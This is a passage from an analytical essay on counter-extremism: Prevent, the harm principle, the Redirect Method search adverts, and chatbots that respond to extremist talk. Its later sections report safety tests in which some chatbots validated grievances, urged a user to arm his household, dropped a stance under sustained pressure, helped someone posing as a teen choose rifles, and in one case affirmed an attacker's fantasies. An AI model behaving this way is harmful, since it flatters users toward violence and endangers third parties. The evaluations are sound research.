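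The inquiry faulted Prevent for turning away a boy who had no extremist beliefs, and the government agreed. These reactions are better evidence of the accepted aim than anything in Prevent's official description, because if the aim had been to correct extremist beliefs, there would have been nothing to regret in turning him away. Whether Channel would have stopped him is a separate question. The inquiry thought Prevent was the available service most likely to deal with the danger, though not a perfect fit.

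The first of Prevent's three formal objectives, however, is to tackle the ideological causes of terrorism, and the programme tries to stop people from supporting terrorism as well as committing it. Its scope includes someone who applauds a bombing but takes no part in it, and any harm he does is indirect. The two cases support step 1 of the argument, that these programmes are acceptable because they avert violence, but they do not show that everything Prevent does meets that standard.

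### Hardy's preference for disengagement

Hardy's application of the harm principle would bring Prevent closer to that standard. It addresses three disputes over definitions in terrorism studies: whether people radicalize when they adopt extremist ideas or only when they act on them, whether policy should target non-violent extremism as well as the violent kind, and whether a programme succeeds by changing minds or by changing conduct. Hardy's rule against government efforts to change merely unusual beliefs settles all three by limiting the state's concern to action, violent extremism, and changing conduct.

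Hardy notes in *When does someone radicalise and deradicalise?* that deradicalization typically means a complete reversal, after which the person no longer believes in an extremist worldview at all. That is a very ambitious aim for two meetings a week. It also covers many beliefs that don't contribute to anyone's death, such as views about how women should dress or who should own land.

On Hardy's approach, the state could have watched and restricted Khan as closely as his danger required without making his release from supervision depend on a change of faith. The approach also deals well with the Southport case, where the knives and the hockey stick attack were enough to justify acting. The term "behavioural radicalization" does not fit that case, because it means acting on extremist beliefs and the boy had no settled ones. The harm principle still applies to him, since his victims' injuries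 would be the same whatever he believed.

But the harm principle alone does not settle the choice between disengagement and deradicalization. Edwards reads Mill as judging the use of power by the purpose of whoever uses it, and an official could try to change a man's beliefs purely to stop him from killing. Hardy's preference therefore needs other support. It would have some if beliefs predicted violence poorly, or if changing people's beliefs restricted their freedom more than changing their conduct did.

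### How well beliefs predict violence

Hardy finds no necessary connection between extreme belief and violence. Hardy cites an estimate that up to 100 million people worldwide sympathise with the aims of terrorist groups, and the vast majority will never commit an act of violence. Hizb ut-Tahrir, an Islamist organisation, holds many extreme views but does not engage in terrorism. Conversely, many young recruits to Islamic State had only a rudimentary grasp of its ideology and joined mainly because they wanted to matter.

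The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko describe this with two separate pyramids. The opinion pyramid rises from people who care nothing for a cause, through sympathisers and people who justify violence, to a few who feel personally obliged to take part. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists and people who break the law, to terrorists. A person can be high on one pyramid and low on the other, and can reach a high level of either without passing through every level below it. Older models compared radicalization to a staircase or a conveyor belt. Hardy considers these comparisons misleading because people do not necessarily progress from the first stage to the last.

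Researchers who start from attackers will probably find grievances and radical opinions in most of their lives, but they will miss the people who had the same grievances and opinions and hurt nobody. In *Radicalization's Core*, Derfoufi studied British Muslims who rejected terrorism even though they had experienced the supposed root causes and triggers of radicalization. Some had even had direct contact with violent extremists. Derfoufi found that their radical politics made them more resistant to political violence. A study of people who rejected terrorism cannot show how common they are, but it does show that radical politics can work against violence.

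Beliefs are still relevant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people in a population of a million hold an extreme view, that 20 people will carry out an attack, and that half of the attackers hold the view. The risk is then one in 1,000 among believers and one in 99,000 among everyone else. Believers are 99 times as likely to attack, which is useful information for the police. Yet 9,990 of the 10,000 believers will never attack anyone, and a programme that persuaded every believer to abandon the view would not reach the other half of the attackers.

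A strong statistical link between belief and violence would not by itself justify a programme aimed at everyone who holds the belief, though it would justify considering belief alongside other signs, such as a knife or a list of targets. Anderson reports that Prevent assessments strongly emphasise behaviour, and observes that people can hold hateful views, or want to restore an Islamic caliphate, while refusing to hurt anyone.

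Two cases from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, show how complicated the connection can be. A Norwegian man who had come to call himself a Nazi became involved with the Nordic Resistance Movement. He then found that it advocated violence, which he would not accept, and moved to a non-violent group that campaigned against Islam. In Britain, the English Defence League expelled a man while it was trying to distance itself from violence. He became a full neo-Nazi and founded a movement devoted to violent action. A deradicalization programme would presumably count the Norwegian as a failure because he exchanged one hostile cause for another, but he is a success under the harm principle. The British case suggests that the English Defence League, a disagreeable but non-violent group, may have been restraining the man it expelled.

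### What changing beliefs costs

Many deradicalization programmes work with people who have committed no crime. Critics object that a state that tries to change these people's politics or religion violates their freedom of thought and promotes whatever views the government approves of. Western programmes have often responded by leaving ideology out, or by saying that their work is about attitudes. Denmark's prison programme has forbidden its case managers to ask questions that might intrude on a participant's political opinions.

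Another response is to let the criminal law decide when the state should intervene. The state helps people return to a lawful life after they break the law, and withdraws once they have stopped offending and completed probation. This protects freedom of thought quite well, but help tends to start late, and Southport shows that it can also end too early. In February 2020 a court sentenced the boy for his assault. The youth justice service accepted that it had to assess the risk he posed, but only until his order ended in January 2021. His school made its second referral to Prevent the following month. A rule based on lawbreaking would have covered him from the age of thirteen until he was fourteen, ending three and a half years before the murders.

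Channel relies on consent instead, so a person who refuses cannot be made to see a mentor. The Home Office reports that panels have considered more than 12,850 cases since 2015 and that over 5,700 people have agreed to receive support. Channel is therefore much closer to Mill's missionaries than to Khan's compulsory sessions, because someone else starts the conversation but the person can end it. Police can still manage the case after a refusal if they think a risk remains, and they normally keep a referral on file for six years after closing it.

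Whether taking away an extremist's option of violence reduces his freedom depends on what freedom is. On one view, a general rule settles moral conflicts, and freedom means being able to act within that rule. Murder breaks the rule, so a man loses no freedom when police stop him from committing it. Pluralists deny that any single rule settles every moral conflict, and they regard freedom as the absence of interference. For them the man does lose some freedom, though saving his victims' lives easily justifies the loss. Mill seems to agree with them here, since he thought all restraint was bad in itself and therefore needed a justification.

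The disagreement makes no practical difference to a bomber, but it matters for anyone trying to limit a programme. If stopping people from breaking the rule takes no freedom from them, then whoever writes the rule decides which interferences count as losses of freedom. A government could write a rule that forbids contempt for equality as well as murder, and then say that forcing a man to attend lessons until he gave up his contempt took no freedom from him. Pluralists would have to count the forced lessons as a loss of freedom.

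Counting it also gives the state a reason to prefer disengagement that does not depend on how well beliefs predict violence. Forcing a man to give up violence stops one kind of act, while pressing him to give up a whole worldview also affects how he prays, how he votes and what he teaches his children, most of which may harm nobody. If both programmes would make other people equally safe, the state should choose the one that takes less from him.

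### Whether belief change is safer in the long run

Supporters of deradicalization argue that people are safer when a former extremist has changed his beliefs as well as his behaviour. Suppose a man leaves a violent group because he has a new baby and is afraid of prison. His reasons may weaken when the child grows up or the police lose interest in him. If he has also come to believe that killing for the cause is wrong, he has a reason to stay away that does not depend on his circumstances.

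Duffy is more worried about the man's influence on others. Europe's first generations of militant Islamists did not attack at home, but they helped raise a larger and more radical generation. Duffy traces the Manchester Arena bombing in part to a network of Libyan extremists who had settled in the city decades earlier. People who disengage without changing their minds may therefore pass on beliefs they no longer act on. Duffy concludes that governments have to attempt deradicalization even though it is difficult.

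If this is right, the harm principle permits trying to change beliefs, because doing so would be a means of preventing violence. How much it permits depends on what the older men did. If they recruited teenagers or raised money for fighters, a programme could demand that they stop these acts without asking them to change their religion, as long as it counted recruiting as part of the violence that a person gives up. The argument for changing beliefs is stronger where the influence is too diffuse for this, as when a father talks about politics at home. But the harm then reaches its victims only through other people's later choices, which is also true of many opinions that nobody thinks the state should correct.

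The case for changing beliefs also depends on programmes being able to do so, and there is little evidence that they can. The Home Office admitted to Anderson that it lacked data on what works in counter-radicalization, almost twenty years after Channel began. It said in one presentation that 90% of people who left Channel in 2022–23 did so with their risk reduced, but officials could not tell Anderson where the figure came from. An independent evaluation by the research company Ipsos and University College London is due to finish by the end of 2026. Anderson did not expect the current evaluations to capture long-term effects, which the argument for lasting safety depends on.

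By most accounts, the overwhelming majority of convicted terrorists do not reoffend. Duffy warns that this proves little about deradicalization, because nobody knows whether a programme was responsible or whether the offenders changed their beliefs. Some live peacefully while still committed to a violent worldview. This weakens the claim that people must change their beliefs to stop offending, though changing them may still make a relapse less likely.

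The narrowest version of the reply is the most defensible. The Norwegian was safe because of one belief, that he must not use violence, though he kept many others that most of his neighbours would have found repellent. A mentor who wants lasting safety can work on that belief and leave the rest of the worldview alone. This is less than deradicalization in Hardy's sense but more than disengagement, because it tries to change a person's mind. Attempting it with Khan would have been legitimate, even if he had been compelled to take part, because he was dangerous as a result of believing that he was permitted to kill people. That reason does not apply to someone whose values permit no violence, however unpopular those values are.

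## Search advertising against extremist recruitment

The Redirect Method shows people who search for extremist material an advert that leads to videos against it. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, and Moonshot, a London company that works against violent extremism, first tried it in 2016 on people looking for Islamic State propaganda. The method relies on little more than what a stranger has just typed, and the advertiser knows far less than the officers who assessed the Southport attacker, who could visit him at home and ask his school about him.

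### From search term to video

Jigsaw's Yasmin Green explained the pilot in the Brookings Institution's *Disrupting ISIS Recruitment Online* (2016), the transcript of a public discussion. The first task was to find search terms that sympathisers used but people following the news did not. Researchers studied Islamic State's recruiting material, and Jigsaw interviewed former members and supporters. Their list included slogans, such as the Arabic for "enduring and expanding", and the names of the group's media outlets. These names were useful because sympathisers tended to distrust ordinary news. One British girl, who had tried to join at sixteen, told Green she had assumed the opposite of whatever the BBC reported was true.

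Jigsaw's partners then bought adverts against these terms. Some appeared as text above the search results, others as images on websites or as clips before YouTube videos. The adverts addressed questions that recruiters claimed to answer, such as whether Islamic State had any religious authority and how well it governed, without moralising. Anyone who clicked reached a YouTube playlist. The playlists drew on 116 existing videos by imams, defectors and citizen journalists, not all of whom had set out to counter Islamic State.

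The pilot lasted eight weeks and used 1,700 search terms, according to The Intercept's *Google Program to Deradicalize Jihadis Will Be Used for Right-Wing American Extremists* (2016). It reached about 320,000 people in English and Arabic, who watched more than half a million minutes of video, or roughly a minute and a half each. Green said Jigsaw could not measure how many people the campaign had dissuaded from joining.

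### Clicks, minutes and conversations

In 2018 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared the method's adverts with ordinary marketing. Chicago Policy Review's *Can Online Ads Help Prevent Violent Extremism?* (2019) reports that the adverts against jihadist content had a click-through rate of 3.2%, the same as an average campaign, and those against far-right content had a rate of 2.2%. People who clicked watched the videos for an average of 10 to 59 seconds, depending on the playlist. RAND could not show that anyone's beliefs or behaviour had changed.

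A larger American campaign in 2019 left the same gap. Moonshot and the Anti-Defamation League, which fights antisemitism, ran it in every county. Google displayed the adverts more than 200,000 times, and they drew over 4,500 clicks and about 6,000 minutes of viewing. The Washington Institute's *The Search for Extremism* acknowledges some viewers may have been "hate watching". It suggests they might otherwise have spent those minutes on extremist videos, but the search results were still there afterwards, so a viewer could easily have watched both.

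The same article presents results from the weeks after the El Paso shooting of August 2019 as a sign of the method's promise. Displays of the adverts against white supremacism rose by 104% but clicks rose by only 59%, so each display was about a fifth less likely to draw a click than before. More encouragingly, viewing time on one playlist rose by 224%.

Better targeting has not obviously helped. In Canada, Moonshot matched some playlists to particular conspiracy theories, but its *Redirect Method Canada* (2021) found that people did not watch these for significantly longer than the others. The Canadian ads were displayed 171,382 times and drew 2,583 clicks.

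Some later campaigns offered a conversation with a person instead of videos. Moonshot's co-founder Vidhya Ramalingam told the Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at West Point, that American neo-Nazis were 48% more likely than a comparison group to engage with messages about mental health. Ramalingam concluded that such messages are a good way to start a conversation, not that extremists are more often mentally ill.

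A conversation with a counsellor is better evidence than a click, but few people get that far. Gizmodo Australia reported that 57,523 prompts in a Facebook pilot led to 2,288 clicks and 25 conversations. Moonshot's *Somewhere Trusted to Turn* reports that 178,717 offers to people viewing violent material in New Zealand in 2025 produced eight requests for help. Moonshot's *Countering Radicalization to Violence in Ontario and Quebec* records 44,508 displays, 786 visits to counselling websites, 22 conversations and four people who registered and stayed in contact for several months. At least one of the Canadians had spoken of violent impulses and, by Moonshot's account, found more hopeful alternatives. The campaign was worth its full cost if that person would otherwise have attacked someone, but nobody can know whether that is the case.

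An evaluator could learn more by showing the material to a random half of an audience and comparing what the two halves do afterwards. Saltman, Kooti and Vockery (2023), in *New Models for Deploying Counterspeech*, made this kind of comparison on Facebook with people who engaged with Islamist extremist content. RAND's *Evaluating Programs That Counter Violent Extremism* notes that the field has rarely used randomised trials. Measuring attitudes can also show that a campaign did harm. RAND's *Countering Violent Extremism in Indonesia* found that a social media campaign for tolerance improved some attitudes but also had negative effects.

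None of the Redirect evaluations measured whether the method prevented violence. For now, the case for it has to rest on what its operators are trying to prevent and on how little it burdens the people who see the adverts.

### How the list of subjects grew

*A Blueprint for Bypassing Extremism*, the original guide to the method, proposed using it against "other types of violent recruiting discourses". By 2022, Moonshot had taken the method well beyond recruitment and had run campaigns in more than 39 countries. It described its work that year for *The Redirect Method* (2023), the Radicalisation Awareness Network's entry in a European Union collection of prevention practices. Moonshot's *The Redirect* describes the videos as countering "socially harmful narratives, arguments and beliefs", a phrase that does not mention violence.

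| Subject | Reason the operators gave | What the reason names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Islamic State recruitment, 2016 | Jigsaw wanted to reach people whom recruiters might win over | Violence |
| White supremacism, United States, 2019 | Extremists killed at least 50 people in 2018, and white supremacists did most of the killing, as the Washington Institute recounts | Violence |
| Far-right conspiracy theories, Canada, 2019–20 | Moonshot held that they draw in the curious and reinforce the committed | A belief, as a route to violent ideology |
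| Violent misogyny, Canada, 2021–22 | Moonshot pointed to attacks in Toronto and Sudbury | Violence |
| Gore and gang material, New Zealand, 2025 | Moonshot argued that it can distress viewers, a few of whom may be on a path to violence | Harm to the viewer, and violence |
| Disinformation | Moonshot counts it among "online harms" | Unspecified harm |
| Irregular migration | Moonshot's entry for the Radicalisation Awareness Network lists it under content with "the capacity to cause harm" | Unspecified harm |

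The operators of these campaigns always named a harm, and never opposed a value merely because people dislike it. This is some evidence that they accept harm as the limit. But the named harms became vaguer as the list of campaigns grew. False claims about a vaccine and about an actor's marriage are both disinformation, but only the first can kill people. Someone who crosses a border without papers mostly endangers himself, and whether he harms anybody else is politically contested. Raz complained that "harm" has little content without a theory of what people owe one another, and his complaint applies well to "online harms".

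A campaign justified as preventing violence can also target people who only hold a belief. The Canadian search terms included "Prepare for race war", which at least suggests an interest in violence, but also "Hitler was right", which is only an opinion. The latter accounted for nearly half of the searches about admired extremists.

The conspiracy theories are a harder case because they have inspired violence, but only through the choices of very few believers. One of them, the "great replacement", holds that elites are deliberately replacing white populations, and the El Paso attacker's manifesto cited the related theory of "white genocide". Moonshot recorded more than 25,000 searches for such theories in just over a year. Facebook later used its redirect tool for searches about QAnon, another conspiracy theory.

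Life After Hate's *Working with Facebook to Help Individuals Leave Behind Hate Groups* defends acting early by arguing that "Radicalization doesn't begin with violence" and often starts with grievances. That is true of many attackers, but grievances are extremely common, so the argument would justify approaching almost anyone.

The campaign against misogyny targeted content by "incels", men who blame women or society for their lack of sexual partners. Its high-risk search terms included "looksmax org", which refers to men's efforts to become better-looking. Clients told counsellors that modern society discriminates against men, an opinion many peaceful people share. But the adverts offered help with loneliness and anger, which is a less direct attempt to change values than a video attacking that opinion.

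### Henschke and Reed's framework

Henschke and Reed (2021), in *Toward an Ethical Framework for Countering Extremist Propaganda Online*, discuss redirection alongside harsher responses such as removing content. Their framework covers free speech, moral authority, transparency, privacy and efficacy. On free speech, they argue that a government or company that restricts extremist speech because of the harm it may cause must show that the harm is "significant and likely", and not only that the speech is extremist.

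Henschke and Reed also accept two further grounds for restriction. One is significant offence, for example when someone revels in the details of a victim's murder, and the other is a persistent pattern of extremist communication. Both go further than Mill would. They concede that "significant" is undefined even though the framework depends heavily on it.

This demand applies to restrictions on speech, and redirection does not restrict speech. Henschke and Reed themselves point out that the adverts do not change the search results. A campaign against a harmless belief could therefore pass the free speech test.

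It would have more trouble with their views on manipulation. They worry that a state that tries to change its citizens' beliefs may be sliding towards authoritarianism, and they judge such efforts by their motives and means. They call it "deeply problematic" for a government to change core beliefs through deception and exploitation, and they think a campaign that can succeed only by deceiving people should be redesigned. They would also have a liberal democracy intervene directly only on beliefs whose danger and public offensiveness are significant. So, in their view, a government campaign must still target dangerous beliefs, even when it restricts nobody's speech.

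Henschke and Reed are more relaxed about paternalism. They think that when the state intervenes because someone is a risk to himself, the intervention implies respect and care for him. Tsai would ask whether it also implies distrust of his judgement.

Finally, the benefits of any response must outweigh the rights violations and harms it causes. The Redirect Method has no measured effect on violence to count as a benefit, so it can meet this condition only if it intrudes very little.

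### Whether an advert needs a harm to prevent

An ordinary advert intrudes very little, because the user can scroll past it. The recruiters' own material is usually on the same page, so he can compare the two sides and is better placed than someone who hears one side in private from a persuasive chatbot. The advert is also less intrusive than the missionaries Mill allowed, who could knock on people's doors. Mill's permission for unrequested persuasion therefore covers it, whether or not the value it opposes harms anyone. For example, a mountain-safety charity could show honest adverts against solo climbing to people searching for ice axes without having to prove that solo climbing endangers others.

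But the pilot's adverts were not entirely honest. Moonshot's co-founder Ross Frenett told the Brookings audience that adverts did best when they looked as if they might lead to "some good ISIS content". Click rates ranged from under 1% to over 10%, and adverts that looked dull or opposed to Islamic State tended to do badly. Under one video, which Frenett thought slightly too ambiguous, a few viewers asked whether it was an advert for ISIS. In Canada, someone who searched for "Prepare for race war" could see an advert that began "Threats to your identity. Should you be worried?"

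Moonshot now says that its approach reduces "bait-and-switch" advertising, in which people find something very different from what they were looking for. Its stated concern is that such viewers leave, which is about effectiveness rather than honesty. If unfair means are acceptable only to prevent serious harm, such disguise is easy to excuse when the alternative is a recruiter for a group that kills and enslaves people, but not in a campaign against an unpopular opinion about marriage.

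Facebook's version also interferes more than Google's adverts do. It replaces the top search result with a link to help, according to Police Professional's *Facebook to redirect users away from extremist searches* (2022). In the pilot, Facebook told users that their keywords might be associated with "dangerous groups and individuals". That is fair when someone has searched for a neo-Nazi organisation, but the same notice on searches for a small, peaceful sect would brand its members as dangerous, which is close to what Mill considered the worst offence in a controversy.

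Search advertising also intrudes on privacy. The Washington Institute's article recommends search data because they offer "a unique window into the true thoughts and feelings" of the audience, and people may object to being observed this way. Ramalingam said Moonshot does not look at IP addresses or anyone's search history, which limits the intrusion considerably. A campaign that kept a file on each searcher would need a much stronger reason.

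It would also need better evidence of danger than a search term provides. The American campaign showed no advert to people who searched only for *The Turner Diaries*, a white supremacist novel, but did show one if they added "PDF". The operators took this as a clear sign that the person intended to read the book. That may be right, but a historian would type the same thing. Moonshot acknowledges in its report on Ontario and Quebec that a Google search cannot establish a person's intent.

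Ramalingam counted over 200,000 searches aligned with the violent far right in the United States in 2017, a year in which domestic extremists of all kinds killed 37 people. Hardly any of those searches can have come from someone about to kill. An advert can reasonably be shown on such weak evidence, because the historian who sees it by mistake loses only a second or two. Evidence this weak does not justify a police visit, or a chatbot that keeps questioning someone about his beliefs after one suspicious message.

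## Chatbots that respond to extremist talk

People tell chatbots about their lives at length, so the company behind a chatbot usually has much more information about a user than one search term would provide. A few attackers appear to have used chatbots to plan violence. Companies have usually responded to extremist talk by refusing the request or closing the account. In 2026 several organisations were working on a different response, in which the chatbot challenges what the user says or refers them to someone who can help.

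### After Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people and injured at least 25 in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. Windeler and Rice write in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* that the shooter allegedly used ChatGPT to plan the attack. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had banned the shooter but did not contact the local police, even though its own safety team had recommended doing so. When OpenAI revealed the ban, the Canadian government threatened to intervene. Such a ban does not make a dangerous person less dangerous, and it leaves the company unable to monitor them.

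Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* describes a service for people who show signs of violent extremism, which the New Zealand startup ThroughLine was developing by April 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already hired ThroughLine to direct users in personal crises to helplines. Its founder, Elliot Taylor, expected the new service to combine a specially trained chatbot with referrals to mental health services staffed by humans. ThroughLine was discussing guidance with the Christchurch Call, which governments and technology companies set up after a terrorist murdered 51 people at two New Zealand mosques in 2019. The technology was in testing, with no release date, and Taylor had not decided whether the service would alert the authorities to dangerous users.

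Taylor argues for the service by saying that people tell a chatbot things they would be too embarrassed to tell a person. If the chatbot ends the conversation, nobody else knows what they said, and they may still have no support. They may also move to a less regulated service. Reuters cites a 2025 study from New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, which found that heavier moderation had sent sympathisers of militant groups to such services, including Telegram.

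Offering support is kinder than a ban, but it needs a more careful justification because a chatbot trained to respond to extremism will probably try to change the user's values, which a ban leaves alone. The user may only have wanted to complain about the news. Galen Lamphere-Englund, an adviser to the Christchurch Call, also hoped to offer the product to parents and to moderators of gaming forums. Mill's principle would leave parents free to use it on their children, but adults on a gaming forum have the same claim to be left alone as other adults.

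### Ten chatbots and 1,800 replies

In July 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London organisation that studies extremism, published *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), a large test of how ten chatbots respond to extremist talk. Three were "companions" that companies market as friends or partners. The conversations covered antisemitism, misogyny and anti-migrant hate. In each subject, the researchers played a user at three phases: curious or aggrieved but not yet extremist, already holding extremist views, and wanting to act on them.

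For each combination of subject and phase, two analysts each held a conversation of up to ten messages with every chatbot, producing 180 conversations and about 1,800 replies. Both analysts used the same first two messages. They then followed a loose script and pressed harder where a chatbot seemed to be yielding, but they did not try to trick it into bypassing its safeguards. Afterward, they sorted the replies into types and scored each for risk from 1 (none) to 5 (critical).

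| Chatbot | Kind | Average risk | Replies scored 4 or higher, of about 180 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arya (Gab.ai) | Fringe | 4.2 | 162 |
| Nomi | Companion | 2.2 | 22 |
| Replika | Companion | 2.2 | 6 |
| Gemini | General-purpose | 1.9 | 14 |
| LLaMA via Meta AI | General-purpose | 1.8 | 3 |
| Character.ai | Companion | 1.6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | General-purpose | 1.4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT | General-purpose | 1.4 | 0 |
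| Grok | General-purpose | 1.3 | 2 |
| Claude | General-purpose | 1.1 | 0 |

Arya belongs to Gab, a social network that far-right extremists use. Arya gave three times as many high-risk replies as the other nine chatbots together. The subject of the conversation made little difference to the average score, so ISD attributes most of the risk to how a company designs its chatbot. Among the nine mainstream systems, about one reply in thirty was high-risk. Their average risk rose from 1.6 at the first message of a conversation to 2.1 at the tenth. Nomi's rose by 1.5 points, while Claude's did not rise.

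Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* highlights two of the worst exchanges. Arya told a user who feared crime by migrants to "Arm your household now" and suggested a patrol of "trusted White men". Nomi, after ten exchanges about the harm feminism had supposedly done to men, said it would no longer defend feminism. Both are bad things for a chatbot to produce, but a harm principle treats them very differently, because the first could plausibly get someone shot while the second is an opinion that many peaceful people hold.

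About half of the 1,800 replies were what ISD calls active interventions, which refute the user or set a boundary, often with guidance or sources of support. Anyone who accepts the harm principle would want more of these as the user gets closer to hurting somebody. The mainstream chatbots intervened in 53% of replies to the curious or aggrieved user and only slightly more, 56%, of replies to the user who wanted to act. The share of replies with detailed guidance or resources fell from 45% to 36%.

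### What a good score requires

ISD's scale gives chatbots better scores for challenging the user than for staying out of the argument. To get the best score, a reply had to be neutral, factual or clearly discouraging, explicitly reject harmful premises, and not validate any grievance. A reply that used sympathetic language but set only generic boundaries fitted the description of a 2. A reply that neither endorsed nor clearly challenged what the user said was a 3, a "missed opportunity to interrupt escalation".

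That is reasonable when the user is talking about attacking people, but less obviously so in the first phase, where by design the user does not hold extremist views. Suppose a man complains that his town's hospital is overwhelmed and blames migrants. A good mentor might begin by agreeing that the hospital is overwhelmed, if it is, and discuss later whether migrants are to blame. A marker who read this reply as partly validating a grievance would give it a 3.

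The scale also sits awkwardly with contested values. ISD used the label "rebuttal" for replies that gave counterarguments or several perspectives without endorsing a side, and ranked these below interventions as a safeguard. They made up 21% of the mainstream replies on misogyny but only 7% of those on antisemitism, which ISD took as a sign that chatbots are less firm about hostility to women. For a claim that women deserve violence, the criticism is fair. But a chatbot that set out both sides of an argument about immigration levels or family policy would be meeting the standard Mill set for the state on disputed subjects. (ISD's own definition of anti-migrant hate is narrower than opposition to immigration. It covers dehumanising, demonising, harassing or threatening people, or inciting violence against them.)

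ISD wants chatbots to challenge users early because agreement can be dangerous even without a call to violence. In the 2021 Windsor attack, a man set out to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after a long relationship with a "girlfriend" on Replika. The chatbot did not explicitly advocate terrorism, but by ISD's account it affirmed his fantasies until he came to regard killing her as a moral act. This is a good argument against flattering users, particularly those who seem deluded, but a weaker one for correcting every user who airs a grievance, because a chatbot can decline to agree with someone without trying to change their mind.

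Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN tested ten popular chatbots by posing as 13-year-old boys interested in carrying out attacks. Eight of the ten were willing to help, and only 12% of replies discouraged violence, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. DeepSeek ended one conversation about long-range rifles by wishing the user "Happy (and safe) shooting!" Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its replies.

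DeepSeek had a low average risk in ISD's test. The two teams may have used different versions of it, but the contrast between their results suggests that a chatbot can be good at disputing extremist opinions and still help someone choose a rifle. A company could therefore improve its ISD score by training its chatbot to argue more, without making anyone safer from an attacker who doesn't reveal his opinions.

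Neither test measured whether a chatbot changed anyone's mind. The users were researchers playing a part, and Tech and Social Cohesion notes that ISD judged only the chatbots' replies. A firm refutation might persuade a real user or annoy him into looking for a chatbot like Arya.

### Elevate and disagreement about early harm

The Christchurch Call Foundation, which supports the Call's work, and its partner Digital Public Square took the problem of disagreement more seriously when they built Elevate, a benchmark that tests 11 chatbots. Windeler and Rice describe how it works. The team writes opening messages like those a vulnerable person might send, based on research into real extremist material. A panel that includes people who help extremists leave violence behind checks that the messages are realistic. An AI-driven process then simulates the rest of the conversation between such a user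 and the chatbot. Judges assess the whole conversation against a set of criteria, and the team checks the AI judges against the human experts' judgements.

Mackenzie Rice, an adviser at the foundation, explained the criteria to Jankowicz (2026) in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*. The foundation held workshops with governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups and kept the criteria they agreed on most. At a minimum, a chatbot should avoid pushing the user toward more extreme views, either by endorsing what the user proposes or by introducing ideas of its own. There are two kinds of conversation. In one, the user is looking for information, and the chatbot has to recognise when to refuse or give only a partial answer. In the other, the user is venting a grievance, and the chatbot has to avoid making it worse.

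This baseline is more modest than ISD's top score. A chatbot can meet it by listening to an angry man without agreeing with him, even if his opinions don't change. The rule hardly needs the harm principle to support it, because it limits what a company's own product puts forward and neither compels the user nor tries to convert him. Under Mill's principle, a missionary could likewise leave the Mormons free without praising polygamy.

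When Jankowicz asked how Elevate separates venting from a path to violence, Rice replied that the further one gets from attack planning, the more "people don't agree on what exactly harm looks like". That disagreement appeared in the workshops and among the people who judged the conversations. Elevate therefore fails a chatbot when a majority of judges fail it. Rice did not think the foundation had drawn the boundaries perfectly at the first attempt and expected to refine them.

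Majority voting is a poor way to discover whether a reply is harmful, though it is a sensible way to score a benchmark. If three of five judges think a reply escalated a grievance and two think it was ordinary sympathy, the chatbot fails just as it would if all five had condemned it. Yet a split vote may be the best evidence that the conversation concerned a contested value. Publishing the splits would let a company treat unanimous failures as urgent and allow its chatbot more latitude in the other cases. Otherwise, companies that train their chatbots to pass the benchmark will apply a narrow majority's view of harm to every user.

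A chatbot's judgment matters more because its conversations are private. In GZERO Media's *How AI is changing violent extremism and radicalization* (2026), Paul Ash of the Christchurch Call Foundation warns that radicalization in private conversations with AI faces fewer checks and balances than on other platforms. The same is true of a chatbot trying to deradicalize someone, because nobody else is there to correct it.

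### A detector for 100 million users

In all these tests, the researchers designed the user to be at risk. A real service first has to find at-risk users, who are extremely rare.

Suppose that a chatbot has 100 million users, that one in a million, or 100 people, is planning violence, and that the company runs a detector that catches 99% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The detector will flag 99 planners and about 100,000 other people, so only about one in a thousand flagged users is planning violence.

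The flag is still informative, because a flagged user is about a thousand times as likely to be planning violence as a user picked at random. But for half of the flagged users to be planning violence, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one innocent user in a million, a thousandth of the rate in the example. Real detectors are less accurate than the one in the example. Blasiak (2026), in *The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE* (P/CVE means preventing and countering violent extremism), writes that false positives are common, that online behaviour gives few signals, and that most detection models classify posts rather than people.

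A second check by human reviewers would help. If they read every flagged conversation, recognised 90% of the planners and cleared 99% of the others, about 89 planners and 1,000 others would remain, so roughly one person in twelve on the final list would be dangerous. At those odds, calling the police begins to seem reasonable, at least where the conversation names a target or a weapon. But strangers would have read the private conversations of 100,000 people who were planning nothing.

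These odds are no excuse for what happened before Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI had more than an automatic flag. Its safety team had assessed a particular person and recommended action.

What a company may do to the 100,000 depends on how much it would harm them. Preventing murder is a very strong reason to act, but sending police to visit each of them would frighten many innocent people and overwhelm the police. Closing their accounts would be milder, but it would still punish them for nothing and do little to stop the 99.

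A deradicalization chatbot raises a different problem. Its operator could honestly say that its purpose was to prevent violence, and on Edwards's reading of Mill that might satisfy the principle. But if the chatbot worked equally well on everyone the detector flagged, about 99.9% of the people whose values it changed would never have planned an attack.

These people would also be unrepresentative of users. Some would be novelists or historians. Many would probably hold views that sound like an attacker's, since a detector that reads text has little evidence beyond what people write, and most people with extreme views never attack anyone. A system built to find violence could therefore argue mostly with people whose values are merely disfavoured.

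The operator can reduce this problem by having the chatbot challenge only the belief that violence is permissible, as a careful mentor would. Unlike a search advert, it can also ask what a user meant before challenging anything.

### What an offer of help costs

The obvious reply is that nobody proposes to send the police to 100,000 people. An offer of help, such as a line saying that the user can talk to someone confidentially, takes an innocent person a second or two to read. That would be well worth it if the offer turned even one of the 99 away from an attack. An offer is also better than a ban for people flagged by mistake, because they can ignore it.

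This seems right but incomplete, and Mill, who permits unrequested advice, would allow the offer. But practitioners are more cautious about chatbots. In 2025 Blasiak, a researcher at TU Vienna, held workshops and interviews with them, working with charities in violence prevention, youth work and deradicalization. They all agreed that chatbots should support human relationships, not replace them. They also warned that covert or pushy use could feel like manipulation or something close to surveillance.

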